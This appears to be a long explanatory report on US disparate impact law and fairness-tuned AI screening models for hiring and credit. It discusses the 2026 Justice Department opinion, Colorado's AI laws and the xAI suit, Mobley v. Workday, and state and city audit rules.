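Justice Scalia set out the case against such statutes in his separate opinion in *Ricci*, where the Court ruled for the firefighters whose exam results New Haven had discarded. An employer that can be liable for unequal outcomes will examine the racial outcomes of its policies and change the policies because of those outcomes. If a government made those race-based changes itself, it would have to satisfy strict scrutiny. Scalia thought it could not escape that test by pressing employers to make them. He wrote that the Court had merely postponed "the evil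 day" when it would have to decide whether such statutes are constitutional.

Scalia thought the law might be defended as a tool that uses disparities to "smoke out" hidden intent to discriminate. He doubted that Title VII's provisions fit that description, since an employer with innocent motives can still be held liable.

His prediction about how employers behave is quite plausible for software. An employer whose screener has an adverse impact ratio of 0.70 can prepare to defend the screener or retrain it until the ratio improves. Retraining can cost far less than a validation study, and Raghavan and Kim report that some vendors already retrain until the statistics look acceptable. Employers therefore have an incentive to reduce the disparity, but the law does not compel them to do so if they can justify it.

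In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. A nonprofit had alleged that Texas approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black areas of Dallas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Kennedy's majority opinion warned of "serious constitutional questions" if liability rested on a statistical disparity alone. It required plaintiffs to show that the defendant's policy caused the disparity, and it gave defendants leeway to explain the valid interest that the policy serves. It also said that courts should remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" and avoid remedies that impose racial targets. Supporters and opponents of disparate impact liability both now rely on the decision, since it upheld that liability but limited it.

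*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, and narrowed the reasons for which a government may use race. A government may still use race to remedy specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute, but not merely to narrow a hiring gap. The case did not concern disparate impact, and it did not settle whether disparate impact liability amounts to a government demand for race-based decisions. If it does, the ruling makes that demand very hard to defend.

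The administration's best precedent is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a dispute over congressional districts. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits certain discriminatory results, and courts had read it broadly for decades. The Supreme Court held that it imposes liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred." Justice Kagan, dissenting with two colleagues, compared the new burden to a requirement to prove intent. The Court thus narrowed a civil rights statute about results to avoid a conflict with equal protection, and the administration wants the same for Title VII. The analogy is imperfect because a state that adds a district under section 2 usually draws it with voters' race in mind, whereas an employer can comply with Title VII by dropping a bad test for everyone.

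### The executive order and the June 2026 opinion

In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. The order said that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, and the Justice Department quoted those words when it announced its own legal opinion. This phrase exaggerates the law as courts apply it, because a plaintiff who shows a disparity has completed only the first of three steps in a disparate impact case.

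In December 2025 the department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law on discrimination by recipients of federal money. The administration needed a different approach to employment because Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII, the employment discrimination law, but not into Title VI. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether the Title VII provisions were constitutional as the agency had interpreted them.

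The office answered in a June 9 opinion that they were not. It argued that Title VII must have a narrower meaning, under which a disparity matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, but it did not declare the statute void. It set three limits on liability and considered all three essential.

The first is a low bar for business necessity. An employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that common selection methods are job related, including aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements, both of which Duke Power used. The office can reply that the suspicious timing of Duke Power's tests suggested an intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court did not decide *Griggs* on that ground. The presumption also fits poorly with section 703(k), which requires the employer to "demonstrate"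 that the practice is job related.

The second limit is the strict causation requirement described earlier, which a plaintiff must meet from her first filing. That would be hard for someone rejected by a model, because she usually gets access to the model and its data only if her case survives that stage.

Finally, the plaintiff must identify an alternative that would serve the employer just as well, including on cost, with a smaller disparity. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The "candidate 2" screener described earlier had a gap less than half as large as the original's, but it would probably fail this test because it was 0.2 percentage points less accurate. The office takes the phrase "equally effective" partly from *Wards Cove*. Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, but the office's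 reading has some older support because the phrase also appears in a 1988 plurality opinion in *Watson*.

The opinion does not cover age discrimination claims, because courts do not treat age classifications as suspect, as they do racial ones. It allows plaintiffs to use statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. Its limits apply to claims by members of any group, and the office rejects the view that disparate impact law protects only minorities and women.

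The opinion does not bind anyone outside the executive branch. In its explainer, *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*, the National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group that supports disparate impact claims, notes that only Congress can amend section 703(k), courts must still follow *Griggs*, and workers can still sue. The center cites *Rise Economy v. Vought*, a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in California rejected the office's reading of a different statute. It warns that employers who follow the June opinion "do so at their own risk." The warning is sound for now, because an employer that relied on the office's lenient standard would have no protection if a judge applied the older, stricter one.

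### Colorado's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination

Colorado tried to regulate AI developers directly with its 2024 AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205), the first comprehensive state law on AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The Act covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Developers and deployers (the firms that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination," defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected attribute. Deployers also had to run risk management programs and carry out impact assessments. The Act did not specify a fairness metric or a maximum allowed disparity between groups.

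Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the Act even when he signed it, and the legislature later postponed its start to June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser. It brought six constitutional claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The company called the Act an effort to "embed the State's preferred views" in AI systems, as Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* (2026) reported. The speech argument seems to fit a chatbot's answers about politics better than a score that ranks job applicants.

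The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, under a section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that lets it enter equal protection cases of general public importance. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) described this as the administration's first move in court to limit state regulation of AI. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Trump had ordered the creation of a task force for such lawsuits in December 2025, and efforts in Congress to override state AI laws had so far failed.

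In its complaint, the government applies Scalia's argument to model tuning. A deployer must monitor its system's results, assess the risk of unlawful differences and correct those differences, even though no court has found anything unlawful. Disparities are bound to appear, so a deployer that fears liability adjusts the system until they disappear. In the complaint's words, "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance." Here, "calibration" means adjusting results by group, not the fairness metric called calibration within groups. On this view, correcting a model for disparate impact is itself discrimination, and Colorado is making developers do it.

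The complaint is right about how a cautious developer might respond. A developer can measure a gap of nine percentage points today but cannot know whether a court would accept the reasons for it in three years, so closing the gap looks safer. However, the Act prohibited only *unlawful* differences and required only reasonable care, so a developer with good evidence that its screener was job related could have kept the gap. The complaint's argument depends on treating a duty to look for unjustified disparities as a duty to eliminate all disparities.

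The Justice Department (2026) also objected to the Act's exemption for measures to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. If the exemption let firms prefer applicants by race, it would be the part of the Act most vulnerable to legal challenge, because it would approve racial preferences in one direction only. But its text covered only systems used solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants, which is closer to wider recruiting than to choosing whom to hire. Colorado could have deleted the exemption and kept the general duty, so a ruling on the exemption alone would not have settled whether a government can require developers to reduce disparities.

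### The pause, the repeal and the new law

The court never ruled on these arguments. All the parties asked it to suspend the case while the legislature considered a new bill, and on April 27 Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed. xAI plans to request a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. Chung's order bars the attorney general from investigating or taking enforcement action over violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling on that request. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. Its wording is not limited to violations by xAI, although Jenner & Block describe the agreement as protecting that company.

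Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, so the 2024 Act never took effect. Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored both bills, called the first "pretty aggressive," according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. The new law applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it drops the duty of care, risk programs and impact assessments and relies mainly on disclosure.

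The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) shows what this would involve for the résumé screener. The vendor must tell employers what the screener is for, what categories of data trained it, what its known limitations and risks are, and how to monitor it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the screener and, within 30 days of rejecting someone, explain in plain language what part the screener played and how to ask for more information. The applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and must not simply default to the screener's output.

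The new law does not require anyone to measure or reduce a gap between groups, but it could still affect fairness tuning. A vendor must notify its clients of a "material update," which includes a change to a model's parameters that is likely to materially affect its outputs. Retraining the screener with a fairness penalty would very probably qualify, since its purpose is to move 30 interview places from group A to group B. If the vendor's own tests had found a large gap, the vendor might also have to disclose it as a known risk. A vendor that never tested would not know of the risk, so the wording gives vendors a small incentive not to test.

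The new law also keeps existing discrimination law in force and clarifies who is liable. If a screener materially influences a decision that violates Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, a court must divide the fault between the developer and the employer that used it. The developer is liable only if the employer used the screener as intended or marketed. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other, and complying with the disclosure rules is not a defense. A developer that tunes its screener to demographic parity therefore cannot make employers bear all the risk that the tuning is unlawful.

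As of mid-November 2026, the lawsuit was still open, but no one had moved for an injunction, and the only filing since April was a lawyer's withdrawal. Davis Wright Tremaine had expected xAI's motion by June 11, but under the order, xAI's 28 days to file appear to start when Attorney General Weiser adopts final rules. Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that final rules would come only shortly before the law takes effect. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reported in *A view from DC* that the new law was still due to take effect on January 1. If Weiser adopted the rules on December 15, xAI would have until January 12 to file, so the law would take effect before any ruling and he could not yet enforce it. Rejected applicants could still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination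 laws, because the order restrains only the attorney general.

The repeal removed the duty that the federal government had attacked, so the government may have little left to challenge on equal protection grounds. xAI could amend its complaint to argue that the new disclosures compel speech, but a ruling on that would not decide whether a state can require developers to prevent disparate impact. The administration still continued its campaign against state AI laws, publishing a proposal in July that specifically mentioned Colorado's repealed Act (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

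### The case for disparate impact law

Defenders of the law point out that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The office's account emphasizes instead that the Supreme Court "controversially" read it into the statute in 1971, and the National Women's Law Center accuses the office of ignoring Congress's choice. That choice is a good answer to the claim that *Griggs* misread the statute, and a strong reason not to read "business necessity" as little more than convenience. But it doesn't answer Scalia's argument, because Congress cannot make an unconstitutional rule constitutional by enacting it.

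Precedent also supports them. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court considered the warning about quotas and still allowed disparate impact claims, with safeguards that resemble the ordinary three steps of a Title VII case. *Callais* could matter for employment law, although the center calls it irrelevant because it concerned voting. The Court narrowed a statute in that case to avoid a constitutional conflict, and the justices who used that method are still likely to favor it. Until the Court applies it to employment, lower courts have to follow the law as it stands.

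The most persuasive reply is that an employer can remove an unjustified barrier without giving anyone a racial preference. The center's example is an employer that rejects applicants with poor credit histories for a job that has nothing to do with credit. The policy may exclude more Black applicants, but dropping it also helps white applicants who once fell behind on a student loan. Duke Power's diploma rule likewise shut out about two-thirds of white men in North Carolina, because only 34% had finished high school. Removing such a barrier leaves everyone facing the same standard, whereas under a quota the standard would depend on a person's race.

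Scalia would answer that the employer's reason still matters. If it dropped the credit check because of the racial numbers, race influenced the decision. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees, and holds that even a neutral policy is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. It cites Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board*, in which an appeals court had upheld new admissions rules at a selective Virginia school. It also quotes *Callais* for the rule that strict scrutiny applies if race played a role in a decision by "a government actor," and adds in its own words that this includes decisions made at a government's behest. Much of the argument depends on that addition, because most employers are private.

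In *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010), the law professor Richard Primus describes three possible readings of *Ricci*. On the first, every race-conscious response to a disparity is discrimination, and disparate impact law probably cannot survive. On the second, the problem was that a public employer responded on its own initiative, so courts could still order remedies. On the third, the problem was that New Haven took something from identifiable people who had earned it, so the law survives wherever a remedy has no such visible victims. The third reading would favor developers who choose a fairer model before anyone applies, but it would offer little help to an employer that reorders applicants it has already ranked.

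Defenders also distinguish measuring outcomes from classifying people, since counting who was selected does not change who gets selected. The office worries that the 1978 Guidelines inject race into the evaluation of nearly every practice, because employers have to check for disparities. Yet it also accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and producing those statistics requires counting people by race. The distinction is a good defense of testing but a much weaker defense of a fairness penalty, because the penalty uses the count to change who gets selected.

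The office is right that disparities are common. An employer that treated two groups identically in 20 independent hiring rounds would have a 64% chance of finding at least one gap significant at the 5% level. Gail Heriot, a law professor whom the office cites repeatedly, goes further, arguing that Title VII makes almost everything an employer does presumptively illegal. The defenders' answer depends on how easily an employer with a good screener can prove that it is valid. If a sound validation study is affordable, a disparity is only a reason to check the screener. If only large companies can afford one, smaller employers will be tempted to tune for parity instead, much as Scalia predicted.

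### What each view means for a developer

The two views differ most over unexplained disparities between groups. They differ less over demographic parity, because defenders of disparate impact law do not say the law requires it. The National Women's Law Center writes that the law targets unjustified practices, "not statistical disparities alone."

| What happens to the résumé screener | On the Justice Department's view | On the view of disparate impact law's defenders |
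|---|---|---|
| The employer keeps the nine-point gap | Lawful if the screener plausibly relates to the job | Lawful if the employer proves that it is job related and no plaintiff shows a better alternative |
| The developer measures the gap | Lawful, but a government that pressures firms to do so invites a challenge | Lawful and sensible |
| The developer replaces biased ratings with a better measure of performance | Lawful if the aim is accuracy, doubtful if the aim is racial balance | Lawful |
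| The developer trains the model until 27% of each racial group pass | Racial discrimination | Unnecessary, and risky unless it fits the rules on affirmative action |

The Justice Department's position creates a problem when two models are equally good. The zero-gap alternative to the screener, described earlier, makes as many mistakes of each kind as the original, so it meets even the office's strict test for an alternative. An employer that refuses it gives others reason to infer that it wants the disparity. But if the employer adopts it because the gap is smaller, the office's reasoning about motive suggests that the employer has discriminated against the 30 people in group A who lose their places. The office could avoid this problem by accepting that an employer may choose the less discriminatory of two equally good models, but that would concede much of what Kim and other defenders of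 such searches want.

Public employers face a more direct legal risk than private ones because the Fourteenth Amendment binds them. If a city police department screens applicants with a model tuned for parity between groups, a rejected applicant could bring a constitutional claim as well as one under Title VII. A private company using the same model would face only the Title VII claim.

A state law that required developers to narrow gaps between men and women would have a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge than one about race. Courts let governments classify by sex if doing so substantially serves an important objective, which is a lower standard than the strict scrutiny they apply to race. A developer that tuned its model to comply would still have to account for Title VII's ban on separate cutoffs, which covers sex as well as race.

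## Would a fairness-tuned hiring model satisfy regulators and courts?

No regulator or court in the United States treats a good score on a fairness metric as proof that a hiring model is lawful. How much the score helps depends on who challenges the model. Federal officials now object more to the tuning than to the gap between groups that it closes, while private plaintiffs and several states still object to the gap.

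### Who can bring a challenge

The EEOC has stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. Epstein Becker Green (2026), a law firm that advises employers, reports that the agency dropped its pending cases a month after President Trump's April 2025 executive order and cut funding to state agencies that brought similar claims. The agency then told staff to close the remaining complaints by late September 2025, according to Jackson Lewis, another employers' firm. In June 2026, the EEOC announced a National Enforcement Plan that gives priority to intentional discrimination.

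NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) reported that EEOC commissioners voted two to one on December 8, 2026, to stop collecting annual workforce figures by race, ethnicity and sex. Companies with at least 100 employees had filed these figures in EEO-1 reports since 1966. The reports counted employees, not applicants, so they could not show a résumé screener's selection rates. But investigators used them to decide which employers to look at first, and the agency will now have to subpoena the figures case by case.

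The EEOC still acts on intentional discrimination, and its chair, Andrea Lucas, has urged white men to come forward with complaints. She told NPR that an employer is in "unlawful territory" if demographic data motivates a decision even in part. On that view, a developer who trained the résumé screener with a penalty on the racial gap faces more risk from the EEOC than one who left the nine-point gap in place.

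Private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact. They must file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but they can go to court even if the agency declines to help. Few applicants have sued over AI tools so far. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives two likely reasons: many applicants do not know that an employer used such software, and the cases are complicated.

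State agencies are the other main source of challenges, and several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. According to Epstein Becker Green, New York and New Jersey expanded disparate impact liability in December 2025, and Illinois and Maryland passed bills to write it into their statutes. California, Colorado, Massachusetts and Minnesota already recognised it. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

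### *Mobley v. Workday*

The main private case concerns Workday, a vendor that sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organizations. One feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match from "strong" to "low". Workday added two others when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight rates how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters.

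Derek Mobley sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening features, and he says they rejected him every time.

Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, but federal employment law also covers an employer's agents. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent, because he had plausibly alleged that its customers delegated a traditional hiring function, rejecting applicants, to its software. She distinguished software that applies an employer's criteria by rote from software that takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. A vendor whose program only removes applicants without a required licence would probably not count as an agent, but one that fine-tunes a model to judge who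 is a good candidate would be much more exposed to liability.

Lin described that ruling in *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, May 16, 2025). The order preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which people with similar claims can opt into. It covered people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs since September 24, 2020. Workday objected that employers used its tools in different ways and that applicants had different qualifications. Lin replied that the central question, whether the system has a disparate impact on older people, was the same for all of them. The standard she applied at that stage was close to mere plausibility, so the order is not evidence that the tools discriminate.

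In November 2025, the plaintiffs asked to add three people to the case, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In January 2026, Lin said evidence indicated that their lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's running list of events in the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination collective.

In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. Workday had pointed to Congress's failed attempts to amend the law to cover applicants, but Lin wrote, according to HR Dive, that the Supreme Court had rejected similar arguments. The federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have ruled against applicants on this question, so a higher court may well revisit it. On July 6 Lin refused to let Workday appeal the ruling immediately.

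A federal court let the California claims against Workday proceed on June 22, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the plaintiffs had alleged a sufficient link to the state because Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under a 2023 California Supreme Court decision, an agent is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are also liable. It also doesn't matter where the applicant lives. If the ruling stands, a California vendor could be sued under California law over a job in Ohio.

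Lin dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans and struck out a theory that Workday was liable as a direct employer. She rejected both because the plaintiffs had added them without permission, and she did not rule on their merits.

In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes, whose members would not have to opt in. Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It called itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

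### What the statistics would have to show

The first step of the age claim requires the plaintiffs to show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused it. They are short of evidence on all three. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

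Workday also compares employers that had switched on a challenged feature with employers that had not, and this comparison could become the most useful evidence in the case. The plaintiffs' declarations describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers in the first group and nearly 500 in the second. If the software were responsible, one would expect some difference, but declarations from people who were nearly always rejected are a poor way to find it. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at both kinds of employer, as in these invented figures.

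| | Under 40, advanced | 40 and over, advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature switched off | 20% | 16% | 0.80 |
| Feature switched on | 20% | 12% | 0.60 |

Here older applicants do worse whether or not the employer uses the software, perhaps because of the recruiters, and the software is associated with a further loss of four percentage points. Workday would reply that employers who switch the feature on differ from those who don't. Comparing the same employers before and after they switched it on would partly address this objection.

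The employers hold the data for such a study. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant records, because its contracts gave it no right to obtain them on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. Beeler did order Workday to hand over its own EEO-1 reports. Workday uses the same tools on its own applicants, so the reports might show what it knew about disparities.

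### Would the vendor's own tests help?

Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the data behind those tests, and Beeler refused that request too. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice rather than business, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator. Mentioning the tests in a public fact sheet did not waive the privilege.

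Secrecy protects a vendor whose tests went badly, but if Workday wanted to show a jury good results, it would almost certainly have to let the plaintiffs examine how it got them. They would ask which jobs, applicants, and attributes the tests covered. Equal ratings for older and younger applicants to the same jobs would be strong evidence against the age claim, but parity between men and women would be irrelevant to it.

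### State and city rules

California's Civil Rights Council comes closest to giving fairness tests a formal role. Its regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. They make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case. A court or agency can consider the quality, effectiveness, recency and scope of the testing, its results, and what the employer did about them. Employers must keep the data for four years.

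The Council chose no metric and set no threshold, so parity does not guarantee anything. If the résumé screener's vendor tested it only once, two years ago, on applicants from other companies, an employer relying on that test would have little evidence that the testing was recent or adequate in scope. If the employer ran its own test, found the ratio of 0.70 and kept using the screener unchanged, the test would help the plaintiff. An employer that keeps its tests privileged may have no evidence to offer when its opponent points out that none has been produced.

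New York City requires employers to publish a fairness metric for automated hiring tools but sets no minimum for it. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two by dividing the category's selection rate by the highest category's rate. This is the same adverse impact ratio used in the four-fifths rule. The original screener would comply with a published ratio of 0.70, and tuning it to 1.00 would make it no more compliant. However, publishing a ratio of 0.70 gives rejected applicants a reason to sue under other laws.

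For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each category that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose 500 of group A's 1,000 applicants and 250 of group B's 500 score above the median, so the published ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 150 highest scorers, and 120 of them are from A and 30 from B, it interviews 12% of A's applicants and 6% of B's.

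Compliance with the law appears low. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide whether theirs do. An employer with a bad ratio therefore has a reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

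Penalties run up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to Mills, but the city has rarely looked for violations. The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The few published audits are therefore a poor guide to how hiring tools in the city perform.

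Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment or hiring, and from using zip codes as a proxy for protected attributes. Employers must also give notice that they use AI, though the state does not require anyone to measure a tool's effect. Parity would be useful evidence about that effect by race and sex, but it would not excuse an employer whose model reached it by using zip codes as a proxy for race.

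New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights applies its December 2025 rules on disparate impact to automated hiring tools as well as to older practices. An employer whose tool causes a disparity must show that the tool is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. As under Title VII, an employer whose tool selected racial groups at equal rates would not need that defence against a race claim, but a fairness score could not prove that the tool is necessary.

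### Age, disability and combinations

Developers usually tune for race and sex but not age, the basis of the claim that has gone furthest in *Mobley*. The federal age law protects people aged 40 or over, and a model can select that group at the same rate as younger applicants while selecting its oldest members at a lower rate. Suppose a screener selects 60 of 200 applicants under 40, 40 of 100 in their forties, and 20 of 100 aged 50 or over. The selection rate is 30% both for applicants under 40 and for those 40 or over, but only 20% for those 50 or over. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia has let workers over 50 sue over a gap like that, while several other appeals courts consider only the protected group as a whole.

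Employers can also defend against age claims more easily. They have to prove that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is less demanding than proving business necessity, and they don't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. But the Justice Department's constitutional objections to disparate impact don't extend to age, so age claims may outlast race claims.

Group metrics fit disability law worst of all. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires reasonable accommodation for the individual, such as extra time or a different form of assessment. It also restricts selection criteria that screen out *an individual* with a disability, so a claimant does not need to prove a gap between groups. Employers generally may not ask applicants about disabilities before making an offer, so they lack the data to compute a group metric. Disabled applicants are also hardly one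 group, since a timed video game might exclude someone with a tremor but not someone who is deaf.

Jill Hughes, one of the *Mobley* plaintiffs, makes a claim of this kind, alleging that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or work patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. If a screening tool marks down an applicant for the eight months she spent in chemotherapy, the employer can't answer her complaint by showing that the tool selects men and women equally. The employer would need to let her explain the gap to someone who could override the score.

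A model can satisfy the fairness metrics its developer tuned for and still disadvantage a group defined by a combination of attributes. These invented figures satisfy demographic parity by race and by sex.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 30% |
| White applicants | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 30% |
| Both | 30% | 30% | |

Black women and white men are selected at half the rate of the other two groups. A New York City audit would reveal this, because auditors there have to report combinations of race and sex. Courts have differed on whether to recognise such combinations. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), a federal court in Missouri refused to let Black women combine race and sex claims, but in 1980 an appeals court recognised discrimination against Black women as a claim of its own. California's anti-discrimination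 statute has expressly covered combinations of protected characteristics since 2025.

A developer cannot simply tune for every combination of race, sex and age. Six racial categories, two sexes and three age bands make 36 groups, so 1,500 applicants would average about 42 in each. At the screener's overall selection rate of 27%, the selection rates of two groups that size would have to differ by about 19 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

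### How employers responded in 2026

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion left employers with contradictory advice about whether to look for gaps at all. Lucas raised a similar objection to the EEO-1 reports at the July hearing where the EEOC proposed to end them, saying they might encourage employers to discriminate (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

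Most of the lawyers and consultants who commented publicly told employers to keep testing. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), the economist Dubravka Tosic argued that an employer can fight a lawsuit only with documentation and data. Tosic and most of the other economists quoted there are paid to analyse discrimination data, so they have a financial interest in this advice. But Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer at a personnel services firm, pointed out that a lawsuit over a decision made today may well reach court after the current administration has left office. This is a good reason not to plan around one agency's current policy.

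Even so, some employers seem to be testing less. Labor economists told Bloomberg that fewer new clients had asked for broad audits in recent years, and that dropping the audits saves money. But Sama Agrawal, of the consultancy EmployStats, saw more interest in combined analyses of race, sex and age, including whether practices disadvantage white men. The table above shows why a company might want to check for such a disadvantage.

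Lawyers disagree more about how to test for bias than about whether to do it. After Beeler's ruling, Maatman and his co-authors advised companies to test under the direction of counsel so that the results stay privileged. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) instead advises employers to negotiate contracts that give them their own applicant data and the vendor's test results. It warns that a plaintiff or an enforcement agency may be able to infer adverse impact if an employer has kept no data on it. A vendor would find it hard to follow both recommendations with one test, because sharing the results with customers makes the testing look like ordinary business rather than legal advice. It could run separate tests for its lawyers and its customers, but a plaintiff would then ask why the two differed.

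Jackson Lewis tells employers not to abandon validation studies, but suggests that they could reasonably adjust how much validation they do. Cutting back to save money seems like a mistake for a screener used in California or New Jersey, since the employer would still need the study if a gap appeared.

### The tuned screener before each body

Suppose a developer tunes the résumé screener until it selects 27% of each racial group and 27% of each sex.

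| Who is judging | What parity would help to prove | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| EEOC | Little, since the agency no longer pursues disparities | That the developer did not discriminate by tuning for race or sex |
| Court, private race or sex claim | No overall disparity, if the figures cover the right job and applicants | That each separate step is lawful, or that nobody lost a place because of race or sex |
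| Court, private age or disability claim | Almost nothing | Equal treatment of older people, or accommodation of a disabled applicant |
| California authorities | That the employer tested and acted on the results | That the testing was recent, broad and sound |
| New York City | Nothing the city requires, though the published ratios would look good | That the employer had an independent audit and gave notice |
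| Illinois and New Jersey authorities | No discriminatory effect by race or sex overall | Compliance on other attributes, or with Illinois's notice and zip code rules |

A developer's log might show that engineers found a racial gap and raised the fairness penalty until the gap closed. That log could help an employer in California, as evidence of a response to testing, but hurt it at the EEOC, as evidence that race motivated the design. The employer would have a stronger defense in both places if the log showed that the engineers had replaced biased ratings with a better measure of job performance, and that this had narrowed the gap.

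## Would a fairness-tuned credit model satisfy regulators and courts?

A small gap in approval rates between groups would help a lender against a state agency, or against a mortgage applicant who sues over disparate impact. It would help little with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer credit. Since July 21, 2026, the bureau's rules have treated the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a ban on intentional discrimination only. As in hiring, federal officials may now care more about how a lender narrowed the gap than about the gap's size.

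### Examiners and estimated race

The EEOC almost always waits for a worker to complain, but financial regulators can send examiners to a lender to look for unreported discrimination. Emily Black, Miranda Bogen, Logan Koepke and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that these examinations drove lenders' testing far more than lawsuits did. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review". The researchers did not interview anyone from small lenders or state regulators, and they finished the study before the CFPB changed its rule.

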